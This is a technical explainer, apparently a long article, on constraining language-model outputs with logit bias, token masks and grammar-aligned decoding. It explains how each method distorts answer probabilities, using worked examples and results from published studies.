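Whether this happens depends on the software. vLLM converts the logits to a 32-bit format before it adds any bias. Near 100, the steps in that format are less than 0.00001, so rounding has no visible effect. OpenAI's description of `logit_bias` doesn't specify the number format. A developer worried about rounding can use a smaller bias. A bias of 30 on letters that start with a combined probability of one in a million leaves about a one in ten million chance of any other reply. It would also raise logits near 1 to about 31, where even bfloat16 has steps of 0.125.

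### Stopping after one token

The bias stays in effect after the model has answered. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, the program applies such adjustments at every step, just before the softmax. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) notes that OpenAI's hosted interface accepts only one set of biases for a whole generation, and that a bias suited to one position may fail at another.

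After writing "A", a model would normally produce an end token to finish the reply. If the letters have a bias of 100 and the end token has none, the model writes another letter instead and continues until it reaches the length limit. vLLM's default limit is 16 tokens, so a developer who forgets to change it could get a reply like "ABAAABAAABAAAABA". The same thing happens with vLLM's list of permitted tokens if the list leaves out the end token.

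The failures from a moderate bias are harder to notice. Suppose after "A" the model gives the two letters a combined probability of 0.001. A bias of 5 raises this to 0.13, so roughly one reply in eight gets a second letter. Code that expects exactly one character will reject those replies, but the error will go undetected if the code reads only the first character. In its recipe example, OpenAI found that a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word "microwave", while 10 produced it too often. It now advises a smaller value if the model repeats the word.

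The effect of a bias also varies with the surrounding text, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't determine the effect of their learned biases from the bias values alone. They measured how much the log-probability of each generated token had shifted and averaged each token's shifts over the positions where it occurred.

Limiting the output to one token prevents repetition in a model that answers straight away. It doesn't work for a reasoning model, which generates hidden text before its visible reply. OpenAI counts those hidden tokens towards `max_completion_tokens`, so a limit of 1 would run out before the answer begins. Raising the limit creates another problem, because a bias applied at every step would also affect the reasoning.

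### Whether the returned probabilities include the bias

If a developer adds 100 to both letters in the previous section's example and asks for log-probabilities, a service could return either of these sets of numbers:

| Calculated | "A" | "B" | Sum of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bias | −4.20 (0.015) | −5.30 (0.005) | 0.02 |
| After the bias | −0.29 (0.75) | −1.39 (0.25) | 1.00 |

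Both rows give odds of 3 to 1 between the letters, so either row works for someone who needs only the odds. Only the upper row contains the permitted mass, which is the sum in the last column.

Confusing the two rows can make an automated system mishandle answers. Suppose a developer accepts any answer with a probability above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person. If the system uses the lower row, it accepts "A" even though the model would rarely have answered with a letter. If it uses the upper row, it sends nearly every forced answer on this kind of prompt to a person, even when the model strongly favours one letter. The developer can check for the two problems separately by using the values from before the bias and setting one threshold for the permitted mass and another for the odds.

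*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an OpenAI interface that added the bias before calculating the log-probabilities it returned. By March 2024, according to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, the bias no longer affected OpenAI's list of the most likely tokens. Providers restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities after researchers showed that it could leak information about a model's internals.

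That change ended the workaround from the forum thread in the first section, in which developers used a bias to bring unlikely options into the list. If an option now ranks below the twentieth token without the bias, its probability isn't listed whatever the bias, and the developer knows only that this probability is no higher than the twentieth token's. To find out which kind of value a service returns, a developer can send the same prompt with no bias and with a bias of 5, and see whether the listed probabilities change.

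vLLM changed its method as well. Its older engine calculated log-probabilities after adjusting the logits, unlike the current one. A team that upgrades can therefore see its reported confidence fall sharply even though the model and the prompts are the same. Starting the server with the `processed_logprobs` option returns the adjusted values instead. These reflect temperature and top-*k* filtering as well as the bias, so they can't give the model's original odds unless the temperature is 1 and no filter has removed an option.

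Street, Siy and colleagues used the older OpenAI behaviour in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024). They wrote seven short stories, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half the statements concerned plain facts, and half concerned what one character thought another believed or wanted, nested up to six layers deep. When they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, they put a bias of 100 on every candidate token, allowed one token of output, and read the candidates' log-probabilities. They added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "False", and counted the answer as true if the "True" variants made up more than half the total.

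GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly, close to the adult human score of 90%. GPT-3.5 scored 52%, which is about chance. For a test with a correct answer, it is reasonable to measure the relative probability of "true" and "false", but this doesn't show how often either model would have answered with one of those words without the constraint.

The researchers sent the candidates in two groups of four: "True", "False", "TRUE" and "FALSE", then "true", "false", "Yes" and "No". Four candidates fitted within the five log-probabilities that OpenAI returned for each token at the time. But if the returned values include a large bias, each group's probabilities sum to about 1 however likely the group was originally, so adding across groups can mislead. Suppose a model gives "True" 0.60 and "False" 0.30, with 0.001 for "true", 0.009 for "false" and nothing for the other candidates.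 The original probabilities favour true by 66% to 34%. Rescaled separately, the capitalised pair becomes 0.67 and 0.33 and the lower-case pair 0.10 and 0.90. The combined total then favours false by 62% to 38%, even though the second group had only 1% of the original probability.

Street and colleagues found that taking the single most probable candidate gave almost identical results, which suggests that the spellings rarely led to different answers in their data. A developer can avoid the risk by putting all the candidates in one request or by using the probabilities from before the bias is applied.

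### Which services accept a logit bias

OpenAI restricts `logit_bias` to "supported Chat Completions models", but its help page doesn't list them. Chat Completions is the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, and the company recommends the newer one, Responses, for new projects. It also warns that support for individual settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Developers can request log-probabilities through Responses too, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*.

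Other documentation is blunter. Microsoft publishes a list of settings that reasoning models on its Azure cloud service don't support, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers developers who use code written for OpenAI's library to call Claude. Support at the time of each provider's documentation was as follows:

| Service | Logit bias | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions (November 2026) | −100 to 100, depending on the model | Up to 20 tokens per position, depending on the model |
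| Microsoft, Azure reasoning models (July 2025) | Not supported | Not supported |
| Anthropic, OpenAI-compatible interface (September 2026) | Ignored | Ignored |
| vLLM (November 2026) | Supported | Whole vocabulary, or up to 128 chosen tokens |

Ignoring a logit bias setting is more dangerous than rejecting it as unsupported. A request that sets a bias on "A" and "B" goes through, and Claude answers as if the setting weren't there. If the prompt also asks for a single letter, Claude will often return one, and the developer may believe the bias produced it. A developer can test any service by putting a bias of 100 on an unrelated token, such as "microwave", and asking about cars. If the reply doesn't contain that token, the setting has no effect.

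Anthropic's interface accepts a JSON schema, which specifies the structure of a reply, but it doesn't return log-probabilities. A developer can therefore estimate the odds between two options only by sending the same request repeatedly. The interface returns one reply per request, and for Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects any temperature below 1. If a model chooses one option 75% of the time, estimating that share to within four percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 450 requests.

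Users have tested some of OpenAI's models themselves to see whether they return log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one tester obtained them for the five most likely tokens from GPT-5.1, but got a server error from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when asking for more than one. Another later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, still failed. Users also reported that some GPT-5 models return an error saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Turning off the hidden reasoning didn't guarantee a result, since the failing requests that users posted had reasoning effort set to "none". None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in OpenAI's current example request. Because closely related models gave different results, there is good reason to test each one separately.

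In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that `gpt-5-chat-latest` accepted a logit bias but not a request for log-probabilities. With such a model, a developer can force a letter but can't directly see how much probability the other replies had. The developer can still estimate it by counting letters under a moderate bias, as described in the previous section.

Street and colleagues left Gemini out of their study because Google's interface didn't return log-probabilities in 2024.

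### What open-source servers offer instead

People who run a model themselves rarely need a large logit bias. In vLLM, the `allowed_token_ids` setting masks every token that isn't on a list. Users still need to get the token IDs and spellings right and limit the output to one token.

The setting for a list of options, called `guided_choice` in Red Hat's example with the three colours, accepts text, so the developer doesn't have to look up token IDs. It also works with options several tokens long, so "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" can share their first word without causing a problem.

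A researcher who only wants to compare options can leave the output unconstrained. vLLM's `logprob_token_ids` setting returns the log-probabilities of up to 128 chosen tokens, however low they rank, along with that of the token the model produced. By default, these are the model's original values. A single one-token request therefore gives the odds between the options, their total probability, and a sample of how the model would have begun its answer. Street and colleagues wouldn't have needed a bias if OpenAI's interface had offered this in 2023.

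Forcing has also failed on open models, as Khatun and Brown report in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024). They asked 26 small open models whether statements were true and offered four lettered options: yes, no, unsure or depends, and prefer not to answer. Many models ignored the instruction to reply with one letter, so the researchers tried to force one with `sequence_bias`, the equivalent of logit bias in the open-source library Transformers. Biasing the output had worked for them on OpenAI's models, but some of the open models answered only "A", and others produced punctuation or fragments such as "Schw". Khatun and Brown left the method out of their analysis.

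Those two results probably have different causes. A model that answers only "A" may already favour "A", and adding an equal bias to every option would preserve that preference. Half of the 26 models gave "A" for most or all statements even when they wrote freely, although "yes" was correct for only about 5% of them. Khatun and Brown suggest models may favour "A" partly because it is also a common English word.

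Punctuation and "Schw" are harder to explain that way, since a bias of 100 on the correct letters would leave practically no probability for any other token. The bias may have been too small for models that gave the letters almost no probability, or it may have been attached to the wrong tokens. The researchers measured the combined probability of the four letters as zero in 17 of the 26 models, so a modest bias would have had little effect there. Stray output at least shows that something is wrong. Code that discards any reply that isn't a letter, or retries until it gets one, hides that warning, which is a good reason to log the raw token from every forced request.

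## Answers that take more than one token

Suppose a developer asks a model what cities should do about cars in their centres and accepts only two answers, "Ban diesels" and "Charge drivers", each two tokens long. A fixed logit bias on the four tokens can't enforce this list because it doesn't control which token follows which, so the model could also answer "Ban drivers".

### A mask that changes at each step

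Servers that accept phrases as options, such as vLLM, work out a new mask before each token. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the usual rule: a token is valid if adding it to the text so far produces the beginning of some permitted string. The first mask therefore allows "Ban" and "Charge". Once the model has written "Ban", the next mask allows only " diesels", and the one after that allows only the end token. (The rule also allows fragments such as "B", which the arithmetic below ignores, along with the end token.)

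The same rule works for a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, such as the syntax of SQL. A grammar can permit infinitely many strings, so the software can't check the text against a list. Instead, it runs a parser alongside the model to track the current position in the grammar and determine which tokens can come next.

Such a mask guarantees only that the text can still become valid. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model writing JSON could keep opening braces until it reaches the length limit. When they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write function calls in JSON, about 5% of the outputs under ordinary masks were invalid. Also masking any token after which the model could not finish within the limit reduced this to zero, with almost no extra computation.

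### Why the odds between answers change

Suppose the model gives "Ban" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of its reply and "Charge" 0.1. After "Ban" it nearly always writes " cars", which isn't on the list, and gives " diesels" only 0.02. After "Charge" it gives " drivers" 0.9. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "Ban diesels" has a probability of 0.01 and "Charge drivers" 0.09. If the developer let the model write freely and kept only the replies on the list, 10% of them would be "Ban diesels" and 90% "Charge drivers".

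Step-by-step masking nearly reverses this. The first mask rescales 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.83 and 0.17. At the second step, the mask allows only one token on each path, so that token gets a probability of 1 whether the model gave it 0.02 or 0.9. Sampling then returns "Ban diesels" 83% of the time and "Charge drivers" 17%. Greedy decoding under the mask returns "Ban diesels" every time.

Each mask preserves the odds between the tokens it permits, as it did with single letters, so "Ban" leads "Charge" by five to one both before and after masking. But these odds compare only the first tokens of the answers. Most of the probability on "Ban" came from "Ban cars", which the mask excludes, so all of it now goes to "Ban diesels".

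Reddy and colleagues give the general result. If *p*(*s*) is the model's own probability for a permitted answer *s*, masking produces that answer with probability

$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)}{\alpha_1\,\alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

where α₁ to α*ₙ* are the permitted masses at each step on the way to *s*. For the two answers about cars:

| | "Ban diesels" | "Charge drivers" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.01 | 0.09 |
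| Permitted mass, first step | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Permitted mass, second step | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Product of permitted masses | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| Probability under step-by-step masking | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Probability among free replies on the list | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The products differ by a factor of 45, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 5 to 1. An answer gains most when the model was least likely to continue towards it. The odds stay the same only if the products are equal, as they are for "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" when these are the only options and differ only in their last token. The factors can build up quickly in long answers. If the permitted mass is 0.5 at each of ten steps on one path and 1 at each step on the other, the odds of the first answer over the second are multiplied by 1,024.

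Masking at each step changes the distribution of whole answers more than necessary, even though each mask makes the smallest possible change to the next token's distribution. In the example, the KL divergence from the model's own distribution is 3.79 for step-by-step masking and 2.30, or ln(1/0.1), for rescaling the probabilities of whole answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, show the same effect in code completion. They asked a model to complete a function call that computes a matrix's rank in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model gave a 57.44% probability to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Under a mask that allowed only existing functions, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%. The mask allowed the model to begin with "matrix" because some valid names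 start that way. After "matrix_", the model put 99.59% of its probability on "rank", but the mask removed that option, so "power" became the most likely continuation.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, has the same problem. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to that setting.

### Grammar-Aligned Decoding

Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, treated constrained generation as sampling from the model's distribution over whole texts, restricted to texts that meet the constraint. Step-by-step masking can sample from a different distribution. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, were the first to define this mismatch as a problem in its own right and to offer an algorithm that provably converges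 to the restricted distribution.

One demonstration uses a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Mixtral-8x7B was prompted for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. Under the grammar's masks, only 30% of its strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had written 0, the masks forced it to finish 00000.

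The exact correction uses one more number for each possible next token: the probability that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a permitted answer. Park and colleagues call it "expected future grammaticality". If *h* stands for this probability, the correct chance of adding token *v* to the text *x* is

$$q^*(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves from Bayes' rule. In the example, *h* is 0.1 at the start, 0.02 after "Ban" and 0.9 after "Charge". The first step then gives "Ban" 0.5 × 0.02/0.1, or 10%, and "Charge" 90%, as it should. Ordinary masking amounts to using 1 for *h* wherever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. Computing *h* exactly for a grammar would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is rarely feasible.

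Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), estimates *h* from its own samples. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every text that could still become valid, so it draws its first sample the same way masking does. It then works backwards through that sample. At each position, it sets the estimate for invalid tokens to 0, multiplies each token's probability by that token's current estimate, and adds the products to get a new estimate for the text up to that point. The next sample uses the new estimates.

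Suppose the first sample in the example is "Ban diesels". The estimate for "Ban" drops from 1 to 0.02, while the estimate for "Charge" stays at 1. The weights for the next sample are 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so "Charge" now has a 91% chance. After the model has also produced "Charge drivers", the estimate for "Charge" drops to 0.9, and every later sample has the correct odds of 1 to 9 between "Ban" and "Charge". The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to those values.

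With two options, the algorithm needs only two different samples, but a grammar may have millions of valid strings. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples with each method on 36 problems, using Mistral-7B, and added up the squared differences between each method's averages and the target's. ASAp cut the total from 2.26 to 1.24 on 15 string-manipulation problems and from 1.85 to 0.80 on 15 bit-operation problems. On six sentence-parsing problems, the total rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.16. On some problems, ASAp had barely moved towards the target after 2,000 samples.

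Getting closer to the model's distribution didn't reliably produce better programs. On one string problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 of masking's. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363, because masking's distortion happened to favour the most likely output. Matching the model's distribution more closely improves accuracy only if the model assigns a high probability to the right answer.

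### Faster corrections

The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid answers. In the example, this takes ten attempts on average. It is impractical when valid answers are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied the grammar for database test files. On the same task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from ordinary masking. Later methods try to get close to the target with less computation.

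Sequential Monte Carlo writes several answers in parallel under the masks. After each token, it multiplies each answer's weight by the permitted mass at that step, which the server has already calculated. It periodically copies answers with high weights and drops those with low ones. Suppose six answers are under way, five starting with "Ban" and one with "Charge". After the second token, each "Ban" answer has a relative weight of 0.02 and the "Charge" answer has 0.9. The totals are 0.1 for "Ban" and 0.9 for "Charge", which are exactly the right odds. With only four answers, there is a 48% chance that all of them start with "Ban", and reweighting then can't recover "Charge".

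In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), small open models using this method outperformed models more than eight times their size on tasks such as writing data-science code. The method also used checks that a mask can't apply, such as running partial programs, so the gain doesn't come from the correction alone. Dang and colleagues measured a narrower effect, finding that accuracy on 1,000 function-calling problems rose from 66.4% with one answer to 69.3% with four and 69.7% with sixteen.

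They reached 71.6% with sixteen answers by training a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. The probability of a valid ending is easy to calculate for the simpler model, and it serves as an estimate of *h*. The largest version of the simpler model made generation 10.2 times slower per token than unconstrained writing. A much smaller version reached 71.5% and made generation 3.1 times slower, so most users would have little reason to use the larger one.

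Markov chain sampling revises one answer repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked answer, cut it at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest under the masks, and decide at random whether to keep the new version. In their simplest variant, which rewrites the whole answer each time, the chance of accepting the new version is the ratio of its product of permitted masses to the old one's, capped at 1. If the current answer is "Ban diesels", with a product of 0.012, the chain always accepts "Charge drivers", with a product of 0.54. If the current answer is "Charge drivers", it accepts "Ban diesels" one time in 45 on average.

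After ten revisions, the three variants had a KL divergence 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking on the bit problems, and the simplest variant did best. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the outputs as starting inputs for a program that looks for bugs in SQLite, a database engine. The share of the engine's code branches that the program reached in an hour rose from 28.3% with masked inputs to 33.7%. The distribution of inputs matters for this task because near-identical inputs test the same code repeatedly. But the variant with the best coverage wasn't the one closest to the target. Each revision can also require generating a whole new answer.

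AdapTrack can go back and change earlier tokens as soon as they lead to an invalid one. In the PyTorch example, the model had chosen "matrix" with a probability of 60.46%. Ruling out "matrix_rank" as invalid lowers that probability to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise picks another opening.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions whose names had changed between versions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. With the newer version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 7% of the names correctly without a constraint, 18% with masks and 55% with AdapTrack. They designed that test to provoke the problem, but AdapTrack also scored higher on 1,000 files of real code that used the same functions, with 49% compared to 36% for masks. AdapTrack usually needed to go back only a few tokens. It called the model 20% more often than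 masking did with the older version of the library and 60% more often with the newer one.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do most of the computation in a single training stage. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record which ones are valid. They then train a small model to predict *h* from the candidate token and the parser's current state. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to each permitted token's logit. This is a logit bias that changes at every step. With perfect predictions, it would add −3.9 to "Ban" and −0.1 to "Charge".

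On 14 grammars for the bit problems, this brought the KL divergence to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's on average. The fastest version with access to the parser took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, probably because the corrected answers were shorter. On four SQL queries the results were mixed, and masking stayed closest to the target on the only query that joined two tables. ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one sample with the full SQL grammar. The small model needs valid examples and new training for each grammar and language model. At the success rate that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found for database test files, 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid examples.

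### Scoring whole options

A developer with a short list of options rarely needs these methods. If every option is a single token and the output stops there, only one mask applies, so the odds between the options stay the same. If the options are phrases, the developer can get the correct odds by scoring the full text of each option and dividing its probability by the total for all the options. For the two answers about cars, this gives 0.01/0.10 and 0.09/0.10, the same 10% and 90% that the sampling methods approach. Scoring takes one pass through the model per option, and the total shows how likely the model was to give any of the listed answers.

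Scoring each option requires a server that returns the probabilities of text the user supplies, and many commercial services don't do this. Scoring is also impractical when a grammar defines the allowed answers, because there are too many valid strings.

### The length problem

Full-option scoring brings back the tendency to favour short options. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens. Suppose the developer adds a third option, "Let residents decide at the next local election". It has eight tokens. The first has a probability of 0.02, and the others have 0.9 each.

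| Option | Whole answer | Average per token | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban diesels" | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| "Charge drivers" | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| "Let residents decide at the next local election" | 0.0096 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The average here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks options in the same order as the average log-probability. A different option ranks first in each column, although the model's probabilities are the same.

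The first column correctly shows which of these exact texts the model is most likely to write, but it is less useful for showing which policy the model is most likely to recommend. A model that would recommend leaving the matter to residents could also write "Hold a referendum" or "Ask the people who live there", so the listed wording gets only a share of the policy's total probability. A longer, more specific wording usually gets a smaller share.

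Length normalisation can overcorrect. Once the model has written "Let residents decide at the next", the remaining words are easy to predict, and each one pulls the average up. Shortening the option to "Let residents decide" would lower its average from 0.56 to 0.25, below that of "Charge drivers", even though its total probability would rise from 0.0096 to 0.016. A developer could make an option win by adding predictable words to it. The averages also aren't probabilities, so rescaling them to sum to one doesn't give the model's odds between the answers.

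Dividing an option's log probability by its number of characters keeps the divisor from depending on how the tokenizer splits the text, but still favors options with predictable endings. Developers can also divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", which reduces the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. The result measures how much the question raises an option's probability, which may not be what the developer wants to know.

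The safest fix is to write options of similar length and style. If that isn't possible, a developer can score the options both by total and by average, and treat the result as unsettled if the two disagree. Lettered labels remove the length problem, but they make the answer depend on how the model handles letters.

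## What the model was going to say instead

In the second section's example, the model starts its reply to the question about cars with "A" or "B" only 2% of the time, and a mask discards the other 98%. How much that matters depends on how the discarded replies would have continued. Some would have given "A" or "B" a few words later, and others would never have chosen either.

### What the discarded replies contain

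| Discarded reply | Example | What a forced letter loses |
|---|---|---|
| Another spelling of an option | "(A)" or "Yes" | Nothing if every option loses the same share of its probability; otherwise the odds change |
| An opening phrase | "The answer is B" | The letter the model was about to give, which may differ from the forced one |
| The start of reasoning | "Let's weigh the costs first" | The reasoning and any answer that depends on it |
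| A refusal | "I can't take a side" | The fact that the model declined |
| A hedge | "It depends on the city" | The condition that would decide the answer |
| An answer not on the list | "Charge drivers instead" | The policy the model would have recommended |

The first token often doesn't reveal which of these replies is coming. "I" could begin "I can't take a side" or "I'd say B", and "The" could begin "The answer is B" or "The question is too vague". To find out, a developer has to let the model finish a sample of replies and read them. Suppose they divide like this:

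| First token | Probability | Reply chooses "A" | Reply chooses "B" | Reply chooses neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "It" | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1 | 0.065 | 0.255 | 0.68 |

The mask uses only the top two rows, where "A" leads by three to one. When the model writes freely, 68% of its replies choose neither letter, and "B" leads by about four to one among the rest. The odds between first tokens can differ from the odds between finished answers because the few replies that open with a bare letter may be unlike the others.

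Discarding an opening phrase does little harm if the model can still write the rest of its reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to start with one of their 20 most likely first tokens and then continued freely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 0.0000003, but its answers were nearly as accurate after either. The same model before instruction tuning did worse with unlikely openings, falling from 70.0% correct to 55.3%. For the tuned model, the opening was mostly a matter of style, but the model could still work out the answer afterwards, which it can't do if it has to give a letter and then stop.

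### Several wordings of one answer

When the options are phrases, other wordings of the same answer can take much of an option's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In its example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Bathtub" expresses the same idea as "Whirlpool bath", but comparing only the four options leaves out its probability, so "Puddle" can score highest. Answers with many common synonyms are at a disadvantage against answers with few.

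Holtzman and colleagues use the correction described at the end of the last section, dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase. Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.004 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question only doubles its probability while multiplying that of "Whirlpool bath" by 40, so "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher corrected score.

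Compared with using raw probabilities, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But on the easier part of ARC, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The correction penalises any answer that is common in general, even when it is right.

Researchers still use this correction, partly to check whether a gain is real. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for each participant on the web pages that person had visited. They tested how often each version picked the same quiz answers as its participant. Agreement rose by 5.0 percentage points when they compared the options' average log-probabilities per token, but showed no significant change after the correction. They concluded that the apparent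 gain came from a preference for generic wordings.

When a model writes freely, it also doesn't always give the answer with the highest total probability, because that probability can be split between several wordings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines questions where the first tokens of the right answer's various wordings had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In 128 such cases, Qwen3.5-9B Instruct's most probable first token didn't begin any of those wordings, and the model answered wrongly.

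### When the discarded probability can't change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, offer a test that needs only the options' own probabilities. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ belong to the two leading options, other wordings can't reverse the choice when

$$1 - \alpha < p_1 - p_2$$

If "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, the probability outside the options is 0.10. Giving all of that to "Puddle" would raise it only to 0.45, still below "Whirlpool bath". With two options, the test is whether the leader has more than half of the model's total probability. The first section's toy model passes because "A" has 0.637. The model with α = 0.02 fails badly because the gap between its top two options is 0.01, while the probability outside the options is 0.98.

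A forced answer that fails the test may still be right, but the discarded replies could outweigh it. Passing isn't a complete guarantee either, because the test counts every "A" as a choice of option A, even one that would have begun "A ban would hurt shops".

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether accuracy improves as the permitted mass rises. They changed the prompts for six models, including several versions of GPT-3, and left the decoder alone. Listing lettered options and adding one worked example brought the permitted mass close to 100% for every model but didn't always improve accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the rank correlation between permitted mass and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions. For curie, a smaller GPT-3 model without that training, it was −0.84, and accuracy was highest with the prompts that gave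 the options the least probability.

Permitted mass and accuracy depend on different things, because a model can learn from the prompt which strings count as answers without learning which one is right. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU options without the question, the options received 67% of the probability on average, but accuracy stayed close to guessing. Adding the question raised the permitted mass by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12. Listing the options can also hurt a model trained only to continue text, perhaps because a bare question is closer to what it saw in training.

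Adding the same logit bias to every permitted option can raise their total probability to 1 without making the choice between them any more accurate.

### The letter and the text in "My Answer is C"

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. A trained classifier identified the written choice. They shuffled the options ten times to reduce the effect of option order.

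Reading the text accurately takes some care. The classifier for the survey questions agreed with human labels on 99% of test replies, but Khatun and Brown found that ChatGPT extracted answers correctly from only 66% of the replies in their sample, compared with 95% for their own script.

On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, Wang and colleagues found:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
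|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Llama2-7b-Chat's two answers differed on half the questions, yet its accuracy changed by only 6.1 points. In many cases both answers were wrong, and some questions that only the text got right offset others that only the letter got right. Mixtral's two accuracy scores were almost identical, although about one answer in eleven differed. A survey has no answer key, so these differences don't cancel out in the same way, and any of them can change the opinion a researcher attributes to the model.

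Disagreement on the survey questions ranged from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were an important cause, but a considerable amount of disagreement was unrelated to them. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of the survey questions. On MMLU, where its disagreement rate was also 51.4%, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" category, though a first-token readout still yields a letter for each one.

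Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six, but showing them a sample reply often made it worse. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama2-70b-Chat was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Later results vary greatly between models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid option letter. The rate was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B, 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and zero for both Gemma models tested, which always began with "The".

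In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used ten setups of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models to predict how real people had answered political surveys. On all four surveys, classifying the model's freely written answers predicted people's answers better than reading the probabilities of its first token, or of the first token after its reasoning when it reasoned first.

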